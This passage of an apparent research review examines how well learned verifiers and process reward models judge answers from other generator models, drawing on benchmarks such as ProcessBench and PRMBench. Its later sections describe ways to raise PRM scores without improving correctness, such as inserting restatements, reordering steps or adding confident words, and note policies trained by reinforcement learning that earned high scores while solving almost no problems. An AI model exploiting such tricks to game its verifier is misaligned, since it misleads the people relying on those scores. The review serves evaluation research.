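| Kinds of alteration held out of training | 64% | 73% | 84% |
| Alterations by a language model not used in training | 58% | 68% | 79% |
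| Real wrong repairs by other systems | 51% | 62% | 74% |

The last row matters most in practice because a deployed verifier has to catch real wrong repairs. The trained model's tests let through 26% of them, compared with 9% of the familiar alterations. The tests accepted 76–80% of correct repairs in all four groups, so the declining rejection rate doesn't come with a large change in leniency.

Mohsin and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing distance from the training data, since the underlying bugs are the same in every row. But the model's rejection rate before any training falls by 21 points, compared with 17 points after full training, and the model can't have specialised in alterations it had not yet trained on. Most of the decline therefore probably reflects harder errors, since a real wrong repair is often a sensible attempt by a capable system, while a shifted boundary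 value is a simpler mistake.

Whether there is also a training mismatch depends on how the benefit of training is measured. Full training gained 19, 20, 21 and 23 percentage points over the untrained model, so its benefit grew slightly with distance. But it caught 68%, 56%, 50% and 47% of the wrong programs that the untrained model had missed, so by this measure its benefit shrank. The second measure is closer to what a developer cares about when each accepted mistake does harm, and it suggests that training on familiar errors is less effective against unfamiliar ones.

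A separate experiment varied the generator and the verifier independently. Replacing the untrained verifier with the trained one raised the share of bugs fixed from 31.9% to 36.5% with repairs from the untrained model, and from 38.5% to 43.0% with repairs from the trained model. The gains were almost the same, 4.6 and 4.5 points, although the verifier had learned alongside the trained model. However, the two generators are versions of one model, and the untrained one is weaker. Singh and colleagues' judges also lost little when moved to a weaker generator.

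The choice of training errors also mattered. Tests written by a model trained only on rule-based alterations caught 66% of new alterations, compared with 85% when the training included alterations by a strong language model.

### Executable checks learned from one model's answers

*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) learns verifiers that are short Python programs. It starts with answers from GPT-4.1, each labelled correct or incorrect. A language model writes several small sets of checking functions. A search procedure then selects a promising set, gives the language model examples of the set's mistakes and prompts it for revised versions, repeating this 20 times. The final sets contain one to six functions. No model weights change, but the labelled answers shape the checks much as training data would.

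To test transfer, they applied the finished checks, without changing them, to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers to the same problems. They repeated the whole process with five different language models writing the checks. The scores below are averages over the five:

| Benchmark | Problems | F1 on GPT-4.1's answers | F1 on Flash-Lite's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60 | 68.2 | 74.1 |
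| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 182 | 57.6 | 58.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 300 | 54.9 | 52.5 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling software functions) | 240 | 76.6 | 55.0 |

On three of the four benchmarks, the checks worked about as well on the second model's answers as on the first's. The best set for IFBench scored 81.5 on GPT-4.1's answers and 79.5 on Flash-Lite's. The paper's headline improvement of up to 54.4 points for the second model compares the final checks with the first drafts on the same answers, so it doesn't measure transfer.

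On ComplexFuncBench, the checks' apparently poor transfer is probably an artefact of the base rate. The score for those written by GPT-5.4 fell from 85.1 to 49.7. The scores match an average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for incorrect ones. F1 for a class combines precision, the share of the verifier's verdicts for that class that are right, with recall, the share of that class that the verifier finds. For example, GPT-4.1 solved 22 of the 60 AIME problems, so a verifier that rejected every answer would score 38.8 on that average, as three of the five first drafts did.

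On ComplexFuncBench, two first drafts get the score that rejecting all of GPT-4.1's answers would give. Both score 49.7 on Flash-Lite's answers, which is the score for rejecting everything if 237 of the 240 answers are wrong. GPT-5.4's final checks also scored 49.7, so they most likely rejected all of Flash-Lite's answers and were right about 99% of the time. The best checks for this benchmark fell from 96.4 to 74.3. Accepting the three correct answers and six of the 237 wrong ones would give a score of about 74. Because only three answers are correct, half of the score depends on how the verifier treats a handful of cases.

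Some apparent successes have the same explanation. The checks that GPT-5.4 mini wrote for IFBench scored 39.5 on one model and 41.5 on the other, and a verifier that rejects everything could produce both scores.

The same arithmetic shows that Flash-Lite was the weaker generator. It solved about 30% of the AIME problems, compared with GPT-4.1's 37%, and about 1% of the function-calling tasks, compared with GPT-4.1's 62%. The experiment therefore tests how well learned checks carry over to a weaker model, but not to a stronger one.

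The contents of the checks give a better idea of what might transfer. The best set for AIME compares the final answer with a field called "reference_answer". If that field holds the official answer, the check is an answer key rather than a learned verifier. If the language model that prepares the inputs fills in the field, the check is only as good as that model's mathematics. In both cases it makes little difference which generator wrote the solution. The best set for LiveCodeBench checks whether the code parses, has the required function name or input format and, where results are available, passes sample tests.

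The best set for function calling is more closely tied to one model's typical behavior. It checks whether the necessary function calls succeeded, but it also rejects answers containing certain phrases, such as "technical issue" or "please clarify". These phrases presumably come from GPT-4.1's failures, and another model could fail just as often in different words.

### Checking steps against supplied passages

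*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) applies a trained verifier to generators that are clearly stronger than the ones in its main experiment. The task is to answer questions that require combining facts from several passages of text. The generator must write each reasoning step as a triple of two entities and a relation, such as (Paris, capital of, France). After each step, the verifier checks whether the passages support the triple and whether it follows from the earlier steps. If either check fails, the verifier names the type of error, explains it and suggests a correction, and the generator tries again.

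The verifier is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its training set has about 11,500 examples, mostly valid reasoning paths and copies in which a larger model deliberately inserted an error. None of the main generators had to supply the wrong steps. Kwon and colleagues found that deliberate errors weren't enough on their own. Adding 848 examples modelled on failures that recurred in practice raised the system's average accuracy by 2.9 points.

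The verifier raised final-answer accuracy for five generators of 4 to 14 billion parameters by 4.9 to 11.1 points over the better of two baselines. One baseline had no verification, and in the other the generator checked its own steps. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.0% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 86.7% to 90.0% with GPT-5.4 mini. These gains are smaller partly because the stronger models had fewer errors to fix. The verifier removed 20% and 25% of their errors, compared with 25–43% for the weaker generators.

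This is encouraging, since a small verifier could still help much more capable models, but it is weak evidence about how well the verifier judged them. The test on the stronger models used 300 questions, so the gains amount to nine and ten more correct answers. GPT-5.4 mini did slightly worse with the verifier on MuSiQue, the hardest of the three question sets. Kwon and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the final answers, not of the verdicts. A strong generator can ignore bad advice or make good use of vague advice, so a verifier that had become less accurate could still improve the generator's answers.

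### What the verifiers that transfer have in common

The most obvious feature these verifiers share is that they can compare an answer with something the generator didn't write. SAFE has the passages, AutoPyVerifier's programming checks have sample tests, and the tests in code repair run the program. Singh and colleagues' judges had only the problem and the two answers, so they had to decide which solution was right from its text or by solving the problem themselves. That leaves more room for shortcuts such as favoring a tidy layout.

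The verifiers also depend less on how a generator writes. SAFE makes every generator use the same format for its steps. In AutoPyVerifier, a language model first extracts items such as the final answer, and the checks work mainly on those. Running a program removes differences in style, because two programs that do the same thing pass the same tests. In the terms of the earlier theory, this reduces the covariate shift the verifier faces. Some shift remains, since a generator could still make unfamiliar errors within the common format.

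A verifier that uses outside evidence can still miss errors that it doesn't check for. In Mohsin and colleagues' study, the tests ran real code and still accepted about a quarter of other systems' wrong repairs, because a test covers only the behaviour that its author thought to check. A verifier that reads passages will similarly miss an error that the passages don't cover.

These studies are also hard to compare because they cover different tasks, and the verifiers with outside evidence mostly faced weaker generators or very small tests. None of the four studies trained two verifiers on the same generator's outputs, one with outside evidence and one without, and then tested both on the same stronger generator. So SAFE and AutoPyVerifier could have transferred better because of the evidence, the fixed format or an easier test.

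## Step-level error benchmarks and transfer across models

The experiments so far compared small numbers of generators, and their verifiers mostly judged whole answers. Benchmarks for process reward models (PRMs) pool solutions from many generators and test whether a verifier can find the step where a solution goes wrong. They could provide a lot of evidence on transfer because few of these generators supplied the verifiers' training data.

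### How ProcessBench scores a verifier

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, generated by 12 open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution. Of the solutions, 400 answer grade-school problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each answer problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which range from competition to olympiad level.

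Three experts checked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. Among the flawed solutions that remained, the first three experts agreed on 67% of those from GSM8K but only 48% of those from Omni-MATH. The discarded solutions probably include many of the subtlest errors, so the benchmark may be easier to judge than a strong generator's ordinary output.

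In one item, the task is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct correctly uses the cosine's 360° period to reduce 568° to 208°. Its third step then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°). The right answer is 152. Suppose a PRM scores the first four steps at 0.97, 0.94, 0.31 and 0.22 (invented figures) and rejects any step below 0.5. It first rejects the third step, where the error is, so it gets the item right. If it had scored the third step at 0.62, it would have first rejected the fourth step and received no credit, even though it rejected a wrong solution.

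For each problem set, let $a$ be the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds exactly the right step, and $b$ the share of clean solutions in which it finds no error. The score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

The second share, $b$, is the verifier's true positive rate (TPR) on clean solutions. The first, $a$, is stricter than the true negative rate (TNR), because rejecting a flawed solution at the wrong step doesn't count. A verifier that accepts every solution scores zero.

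F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of clean solutions passed, which can hide large differences between verifiers. On OlympiadBench, a PRM that Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned on the human labels in PRM800K found 35.7% of the errors and passed 87.3% of the clean solutions, for an F1 of 50.7. GPT-4o, prompted to find the first error, had an F1 of 51.4. It found 45.8% of the errors but passed only 58.4% of the clean solutions, rejecting more than three times as many as the PRM.

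### Inserted errors in PRMBench

ProcessBench uses errors that models made on their own. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead takes correct solutions from PRM800K and has GPT-4o rewrite them to include a chosen kind of error, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a subtly altered statement. Its 6,216 test cases fall into nine categories, eight with inserted errors and one with alternative correct solutions to the same problem. Volunteers checked 10% of the cases and judged more than 92% of those changes correct and reasonable.

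This design shows which kinds of error a verifier misses. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, for example, scored 78.5 on confident false statements but 49.0 on redundant steps. Redundancy doesn't make a solution wrong, so training a verifier only on correctness does little to make it penalise redundant steps. The best open PRM scored 68.2 overall, and humans scored 83.8.

PRMBench is less useful for predicting how a verifier will do on a new generator, because GPT-4o wrote all of the benchmark's errors on request. Natural errors may be harder to catch, as they were in Mohsin and colleagues' study of code repair. Rankings also differ between PRMBench and ProcessBench. Skywork-PRM-7B, a trained PRM, scored slightly higher than the prompted reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview on PRMBench (65.1 to 63.6) but far lower on ProcessBench (42.1 to 71.5). The benchmarks also use different scoring rules and prompts, so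 inserted errors may not explain the whole reversal.

A verifier trained on PRM800K may also have an advantage on PRMBench, since Song and colleagues drew solutions from both the training and test portions of that dataset. The verifier may have been trained on the correct original of a solution it has to judge. Llemma-PRM800k-7B, which appears to have been trained on PRM800K, scored only 52.0, so any advantage it had was small.

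### Whose solutions the verifiers trained on

A ProcessBench result measures transfer across models only if the verifier was trained on solutions from models outside the benchmark. This can be checked for four recent or widely used training sets. Zheng and colleagues used PRM800K, whose solutions all came from a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned from GPT-4. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) used the same solutions without the labels. *ScalePRM* used solutions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct continue them to produce step labels. Both 7B models are among the 12 in ProcessBench.

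| Verifier | Source of training solutions | Overlap with ProcessBench's generators |
|---|---|---|
| PRM by Zheng and colleagues | Model fine-tuned from GPT-4 | None |
| PRM by Gadetsky and colleagues | Same solutions, no labels | None |
| *ScalePRM* | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | No exact match, but 721 solutions (21%) come from other sizes of the same model |
| PRM by Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 351 solutions (10%) from that model, and 397 (12%) from the one that helped label its data |

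The automatically labeled dataset Math-Shepherd dates from 2023, before any of the 12 generators were released, so every result for a PRM trained on it is cross-model too. It is less clear whether the results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM are cross-model. Its developers belong to the team that built ProcessBench, and Qwen models wrote 69% of the benchmark's solutions. If the developers trained it on their own models' solutions, many of its results would be for familiar generators.

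The ProcessBench averages are 31.5 for the Math-Shepherd PRM, 48 for Gadetsky and colleagues' PRM, 56.5 for Zheng and colleagues' PRM, and 67.5 for the best version of ScalePRM. Zhao and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter PRM beat all earlier PRMs with fewer than 72 billion parameters. The verifiers trained on Qwen solutions do best, as one would expect if familiarity helped. But the verifiers also differ in underlying models, labels and training problems, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gap is due to the generator.

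### What a pooled score hides

Scores for each generator would help answer that question, but Zheng and colleagues and Gadetsky and colleagues break their results down only by problem set. Each released item names its generator, so anyone with a verifier's predictions could calculate these scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the most solutions, 371 flawed and 155 clean. For a verifier like the one Zheng and colleagues trained, that is enough to measure accuracy on each kind of solution with a standard error of about 2.5 points.

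Comparing a verifier's accuracy across problem sets doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the mix of generators changes too. Models with 70 or 72 billion parameters wrote 18% of the flawed solutions in GSM8K but 47% of those in Omni-MATH. Suppose a hypothetical verifier finds 60% of smaller models' errors and 20% of larger models' errors, whatever the problem. Its accuracy on flawed solutions would be 53% on GSM8K and 41% on Omni-MATH. The drop would come entirely from its weakness on larger models' errors, though it could be mistaken for a weakness on harder problems.

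All the PRMs in Zheng and colleagues' comparison scored lower on the olympiad sets than on GSM8K. Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 70.8 on GSM8K to 22.9 on OlympiadBench with a rejection threshold chosen on GSM8K, and scored only 27.1 with the best possible threshold for OlympiadBench. The choice of threshold therefore explains about 4 points of the 48-point drop, and the rest must come from harder problems, different generators or both.

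ProcessBench also removes one source of mismatch that a deployed verifier would face. The generators split their solutions into steps of very different sizes, so Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct put the step breaks in consistent places. This makes the experts' labels easier to compare, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a PRM works with a new generator's own step breaks.

### Old solutions with new labels

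Zheng and colleagues argue that automatic labels partly explain poor transfer. Math-Shepherd's labels come from one model's continuations of each step, so they may not carry over to steps that another model writes. The labels also miss errors that don't affect the final answer. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, the share with a wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

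Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, tested the effect of labels by relabelling 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions and training the same 4-billion-parameter model on each version. The baseline labels came from eight continuations per step. The new labels measure how much a step raises a language model's probability for the correct answer compared with several wrong ones. With the new labels, the PRMBench score rose from 38.8 to 58.8, and the published efficiency ratios imply that F1 on ProcessBench rose by about a quarter. Both versions used solutions from the same outdated generators, so better labels can make up for much of a poor result that a developer might have blamed on old solutions.

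*ScalePRM* also improved the labels while keeping the solutions the same, by having Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on each step. This raised the ProcessBench F1 from 63.9 with a single check to 67.5. Labelling with access to the correct answer gave only 66.4, because the checker tended to approve bad steps when the final answer was right and reject good steps when it was wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also emphasises labels. In its comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had large-scale step supervision, scored highest overall, while a PRM trained on pseudo-labels scored very low.

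Gadetsky and colleagues used no labels at all. They took each solution and inserted a "+" after every step up to a candidate error and a "−" after the error itself. They then had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct calculate how probable these marks were. With $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ for the probabilities of the two marks after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+ .$$

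For a solution with no error, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all steps. About 13 solutions went into the model together, so that earlier marks could serve as examples for later ones. A PRM built on the same model learned to choose positions with high scores. The model also gave high scores to sequences in which every solution had the same mark pattern, such as an error in the first step, so Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies when more than 75% of a batch falls into such patterns.

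One PRM trained without labels was tested on solutions from both its training generator and other generators, which is a rare comparison. On PRM800K solutions, which come from the training generator, its F1 was 43, compared with 34 when the same language model scored each solution separately. On the MATH portion of ProcessBench, which has similar problems but 10 different generators, its F1 was 53, compared with 43. The PRM therefore gained as much on new generators as on the one it was trained on. PRMs trained with labels may not transfer as well. Training without labels can only refine the language model's existing judgments of correctness, so the PRM has less opportunity to learn which quirks of one generator go along with mistakes.

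A higher F1 doesn't guarantee that a PRM is more useful. Gadetsky and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight answers to each problem and used ten different PRMs to choose one. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was between 60.0% and 60.8% with every PRM, while choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 69.1%. Zheng and colleagues tested five of these PRMs on ProcessBench, where their average F1 scores ranged much more widely, from 26.6 to 56.5. To choose between whole answers, a PRM has to rank them correctly, but it doesn't have to find the exact step where an answer goes wrong. *ScalePRM* found a similar discrepancy in reinforcement learning. The version that gave only a verdict on each step had a higher F1 than the one that also wrote out its reasoning (67.5 compared with 65.7), but policies trained with the verdict-only version were less accurate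 (34.0% compared with 41.1%).

### From mathematics to code

A verifier might also face a new kind of task. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming, both starting from Qwen2.5-72B. The mathematics solutions came from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, while a language model wrote and labelled the programming ones. They then used both PRMs to choose among programs from three generators. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over four programming benchmarks:

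| Generator | Single answer | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics PRM did slightly better than the code PRM with all three generators. Chen and colleagues interpret this as strong transfer from mathematics to code. Poor labels for the code PRM could also explain the result. Both PRMs also started from a large model that could already write code, so some of their skill may not come from either training set. Adding the original Qwen2.5-72B as a prompted judge would show how much the mathematics training contributed.

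Chen and colleagues also used a measure based on gradients, which describe how training on a piece of text would change a model's weights. They report that PRMs tend to select responses with similar patterns of reasoning. This could explain why training on mathematics helps with code, if good solutions in both areas have a similar structure. It would also be a reason to expect PRMs to judge a new generator less well if it reasons differently. But the selected responses could resemble one another without resembling the training data, and a verifier would go out of date only if it preferred responses like those it was trained on.

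### Reasoning models and long solutions

QwQ-32B-Preview is the only one of these three generators that writes out long reasoning before it answers, a behavior that developers usually strengthen with reinforcement learning. The PRMs helped least with its answers. The mathematics PRM's lead over majority voting was 4.7 points with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 2.4 with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 1.1 with QwQ-32B-Preview. On BigCodeBench, one of the four benchmarks, using either PRM to choose among QwQ's answers did no better than taking a single answer. Part of the decline could be due to the generators' strength, since a larger model leaves less room for improvement.

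ProcessBench doesn't test whether verifiers can judge reasoning models, because its 12 generators are all ordinary instruction-tuned models from 2024. PRMBench does include correct solutions from QwQ, and the open PRMs averaged 95.3 on them. That suggests they don't reject a reasoning model's correct work, but the category has only 165 cases and no wrong solutions, so a verifier that accepted everything would have done just as well.

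One reason to expect trouble on longer solutions is that false alarms add up over the steps of a clean solution. The effect shows up even in ProcessBench, where solutions average only 5 to 9 steps. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained passed 90.1% of the clean MATH solutions, which average 6.0 steps. If its false alarms are independent and equally likely at each step, the rate is 1.7% per step. At that rate it would pass 86% of clean solutions with 8.7 steps, the average on OlympiadBench, where it passed 87.3%. Most of its extra false alarms on OlympiadBench could therefore come from length rather than difficulty. For a clean solution of 40 steps, the same calculation gives a pass rate of 50%.

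Errors late in a long solution are also harder to locate, because the PRM must first accept every step before the error. With a false alarm rate of 1.7% per step, it would raise a false alarm before reaching an error in the fortieth step 49% of the time. It would then get no credit on ProcessBench, even if it could recognise the error perfectly. This wouldn't matter to a developer who only wants to reject bad solutions, since the PRM would still reject the solution.

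These extrapolations assume that a PRM judges the fortieth step as it judges the fourth, but it may be more lenient or stricter on later steps. *ScalePRM* reports that its verifier, when it wrote out its reasoning, had trouble evaluating long solutions from a policy in training and marked few of their steps as incorrect. That kind of failure would produce more false acceptances in longer solutions. Before raising the threshold for rejecting a step to avoid false alarms, a developer would need to know whether false alarms or false acceptances were increasing.

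## Whether verifiers respond to style or to correctness

In the code experiment, PRMs helped least with answers from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, possibly because of the way such models write. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) prints several models' solutions to the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. The solution from NuminaMath-7B, an ordinary mathematics model, has six numbered steps and groups the terms into 50 pairs worth −1 each, but then adds the final 100 again and gets 50. The solution from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, starts with "Okay", repeatedly questions whether the work is right, tries some shorter sums and reaches the correct answer, −50. A verifier that had learned to give orderly solutions high scores might score the wrong one higher.

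This would be a shortcut like the tidy layout in the earlier toy case, a surface trait that separates correct from incorrect solutions for one generator but not for another. Suppose the trait is that a solution contains second thoughts, such as "Wait" (invented numbers):

| | Ordinary generator | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Second thoughts, correct | 4 | 72 |
| Second thoughts, incorrect | 16 | 18 |
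| No second thoughts, correct | 56 | 8 |
| No second thoughts, incorrect | 24 | 2 |

Only 20% of the ordinary generator's solutions that contain second thoughts are correct, compared with 70% of the rest. A verifier that used only this cue would do best by rejecting solutions with second thoughts and accepting the others, and it would judge about 72% of this generator's solutions correctly. On the reasoning model's solutions, it would judge about 26% correctly, with a TPR of 0.10. The layout cue made a verifier accept too many incorrect solutions, while this cue makes it reject correct ones, so a style cue can raise or lower the acceptance rate.

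The cue also stops being useful for selection with the reasoning model. Choosing solutions without second thoughts raises the ordinary generator's accuracy from 60% to 70% but leaves the reasoning model's at 80%. If real verifiers work like this, they should help ordinary generators but not reasoning models.

### Guiding reasoning models with a PRM

Dontsov and colleagues found roughly that pattern. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to guide four ordinary mathematics models and three reasoning models. At each step, the generator wrote five candidate continuations, each ending at the next blank line. The PRM scored them, and the one with the highest score became part of the solution. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for a single unguided solution and then with guidance:

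| Generator | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
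| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |

Guidance improved all 12 results for the ordinary models and lowered eight of the nine for the reasoning models. Most of the declines are individually small enough to be noise (the standard error on MATH500 is about 2 points), but eight declines out of nine would be unlikely by chance. In the ninth result, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained 17.5 points on OlympiadBench, more than any ordinary model gained on any benchmark. Dontsov and colleagues don't discuss this gain, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that PRMs consistently fail to help reasoning models.

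The contrast may come partly from how much each model had to gain. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B solved 74% of the problems in one attempt and 75% when any of four attempts counted, so even a perfect choice among four finished solutions would have added one point. Mathstral-7B had 18 points to gain. But gpt-oss-20b had 8 points to gain on OlympiadBench and still lost about one, so limited room for improvement can't fully explain the contrast.

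Another explanation concerns the training labels rather than style. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) object to labeling every step after the first mistake as wrong, since long reasoning often corrects itself. Once a solution contained a mistake, a PRM trained on such labels might score all five candidates low, including the one that corrected it, and its choice among them would then mean little. They instead label whether an error carries on into later steps or stops, and they used a language model to label 1.7 million examples this way. Under this explanation, the PRM's scores do depend on the mathematics, but it has learned the wrong rule for solutions that correct themselves.

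### Looking inside the verifier

Dontsov and colleagues favour the style explanation because of what they found inside the PRM. They first took 12,000 steps from each generator and, for each of the PRM's layers, fitted a linear probe (a simple regression) to predict the PRM's final score from that layer's internal activations. They then measured each probe's R², the share of the variation in scores it accounts for, on held-out steps.

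For the ordinary models, R² was near zero in the early layers and rose only in the second half of the network. For the reasoning models, it was above 0.6 from the second layer on. Early layers have done little processing, so Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the PRM judges reasoning models' text by shallow pattern matching.

The probes show that information in the early layers predicts the PRM's score, but not that the PRM bases its score on that information. Reasoning models mix equations with short remarks such as "let me check that". If the PRM consistently scored remarks differently from equations, an early-layer probe would do well even if the PRM scored every equation by its correctness. R² also depends on how much the scores vary, so its values for the two groups of generators may not be comparable. For the reasoning models, R² kept rising through the later layers, which suggests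 that deeper processing still contributed to the score.

To find out which features were involved, they trained sparse autoencoders on the PRM. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them, in the hope that each feature will have a meaning a person can recognise. Here the dictionary had 32,768 features per layer, with about 60 active at a time. At layer 15, roughly halfway through the network, they gave each feature $f$ a preference score,

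$$\text{Score}_f = \frac{\bar a_f^{\text{reasoning}}}{\bar a_f^{\text{reasoning}} + \bar a_f^{\text{ordinary}}},$$

where $\bar a_f$ is the feature's average activation per token on each kind of text. A score of 0.5 means that the feature responds equally to both. They kept features with scores above 0.7, which are at least 2.3 times as active on reasoning models' text, and checked them on comparisons they had held back.

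Dontsov and colleagues inspected the text that activated each of the 50 remaining features. They judged that 10 responded to mathematical content, such as the words "slope" and "remainder", and 40 to formatting, including white space, punctuation and Unicode symbols.

It is easy to read too much into the 80% figure. The features were selected because they distinguish reasoning models' text from ordinary models' text, and the two differ a great deal in formatting. A verifier that checked mathematics perfectly would probably also have internal features for white space and punctuation, and the same selection would find them. A useful comparison would be the share of formatting features among those that respond more to ordinary models' text. If that were also 80%, the finding would reveal little about reasoning models in particular.

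More importantly, the analysis doesn't show that the 40 features affect the score. A direct test would set them to zero, rerun the PRM and check whether its scores changed and its guidance improved. As it stands, the results show that the PRM detects the unusual formatting of reasoning models, but not that this formatting raises or lowers its scores. Dontsov and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting features is subjective, that they studied a single PRM and that they couldn't inspect its full training data.

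### Editing solutions without changing their meaning

A simpler test is to change a solution's style but not its mathematics, then compare the scores. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack*, using ProcessBench solutions and two PRMs, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and the same Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. GPT-4o rephrased the steps, made them wordier or terser, or reordered the text within a step. For example, it changed "Compute the sum of the first three terms" to "Add the initial three numbers together". GPT-4o also checked that the mathematics was unchanged, and the researchers inspected pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5.

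The edits hardly changed the PRMs' scores, which run from 0 to 1. For both PRMs and every kind of edit, the average change was between −0.01 and −0.04, with a standard deviation of at most 0.08. These figures imply that no kind of edit changed the scores of more than about 3% of solutions by 0.5 or more. The true share might be a little higher, because the researchers manually checked only pairs with large score changes, and discarding any of those pairs would have made the PRMs look more stable.

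This is good evidence that the two PRMs don't depend much on wording. It is less relevant to the trait in the table above, because the edits reworded tidy solutions but kept them tidy, and none became the kind of monologue that Qwen3-8B writes. Although the PRMs were steady under these edits, policies trained against them with reinforcement learning still earned high scores while getting almost no problems right.

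Other studies do find that length affects scores. *CoLD* (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 make steps wordier without changing their logic, and found that PRMs gave the longer steps higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested general reward models on answers to mathematics problems that had been lengthened or shortened but kept correct. A reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, favoured verbose answers, while state-of-the-art ones could overcorrect and penalise them. One verifier might therefore score a wordy new generator too high, and another might score it too low.

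The result in *CoLD* is compatible with Tiwari and colleagues' because *CoLD* examines scores for individual steps, while Tiwari and colleagues scored whole solutions. They used the score of the lowest-scoring step with the Qwen PRM and of the last step with the Skywork PRM, so higher scores on the other steps wouldn't change a solution's score.

### Inserting and reordering steps

The choice of rule matters even more in Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*. They took 4,687 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, about half of which they had deliberately corrupted, and changed them in three ways. One inserted steps that only restate earlier ones, such as "Let me restate what we have so far". Another changed the order of steps that don't depend on each other. The last added words like "Clearly" or "By definition". A solution's score was the average over its steps, and the table shows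 the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%:

| PRM | Restatements inserted | Steps reordered | Confident words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Shihab and colleagues derive how restatements affect an average. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and $m$ inserted steps have an average score of $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$, the solution's score changes by

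$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r\right).$$

Suppose five steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, for an average of 0.76. Adding five harmless restatements that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.855, an increase of 12.5%, even though the faulty third step is still there and the lowest score is still 0.2. Because restatements aren't wrong, the PRM could judge every step correctly and the solution's average would still rise. The 47.6% figure is therefore largely a result of averaging the step scores.

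If scores can't exceed 1, a solution that starts above 0.91 can't gain 10%, so all the solutions that met the 10% criterion for inflation started lower. Many of them may have been the corrupted ones, which would be the worst outcome for a developer. But the criterion is relative, so it also counts a rise from 0.05 to 0.06, which would rarely change a decision.

The correlation between score and correctness is more informative because it falls only if the edits make good and bad solutions harder to tell apart. Adding restatements lowered it from 0.43 to 0.35 for the Qwen PRM, and reordering steps lowered it from 0.38 to 0.23 for Math-Shepherd. Reordering doesn't add steps, so averaging can't explain Math-Shepherd's drop, which suggests that its scores depend on where a step appears. The correlation for RLHFlow-PRM-8B was only 0.10 before the edits, so it had little room to fall, even though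 the model looks robust in the table. The correlation for a prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell by at most 0.014 under any of the edits.

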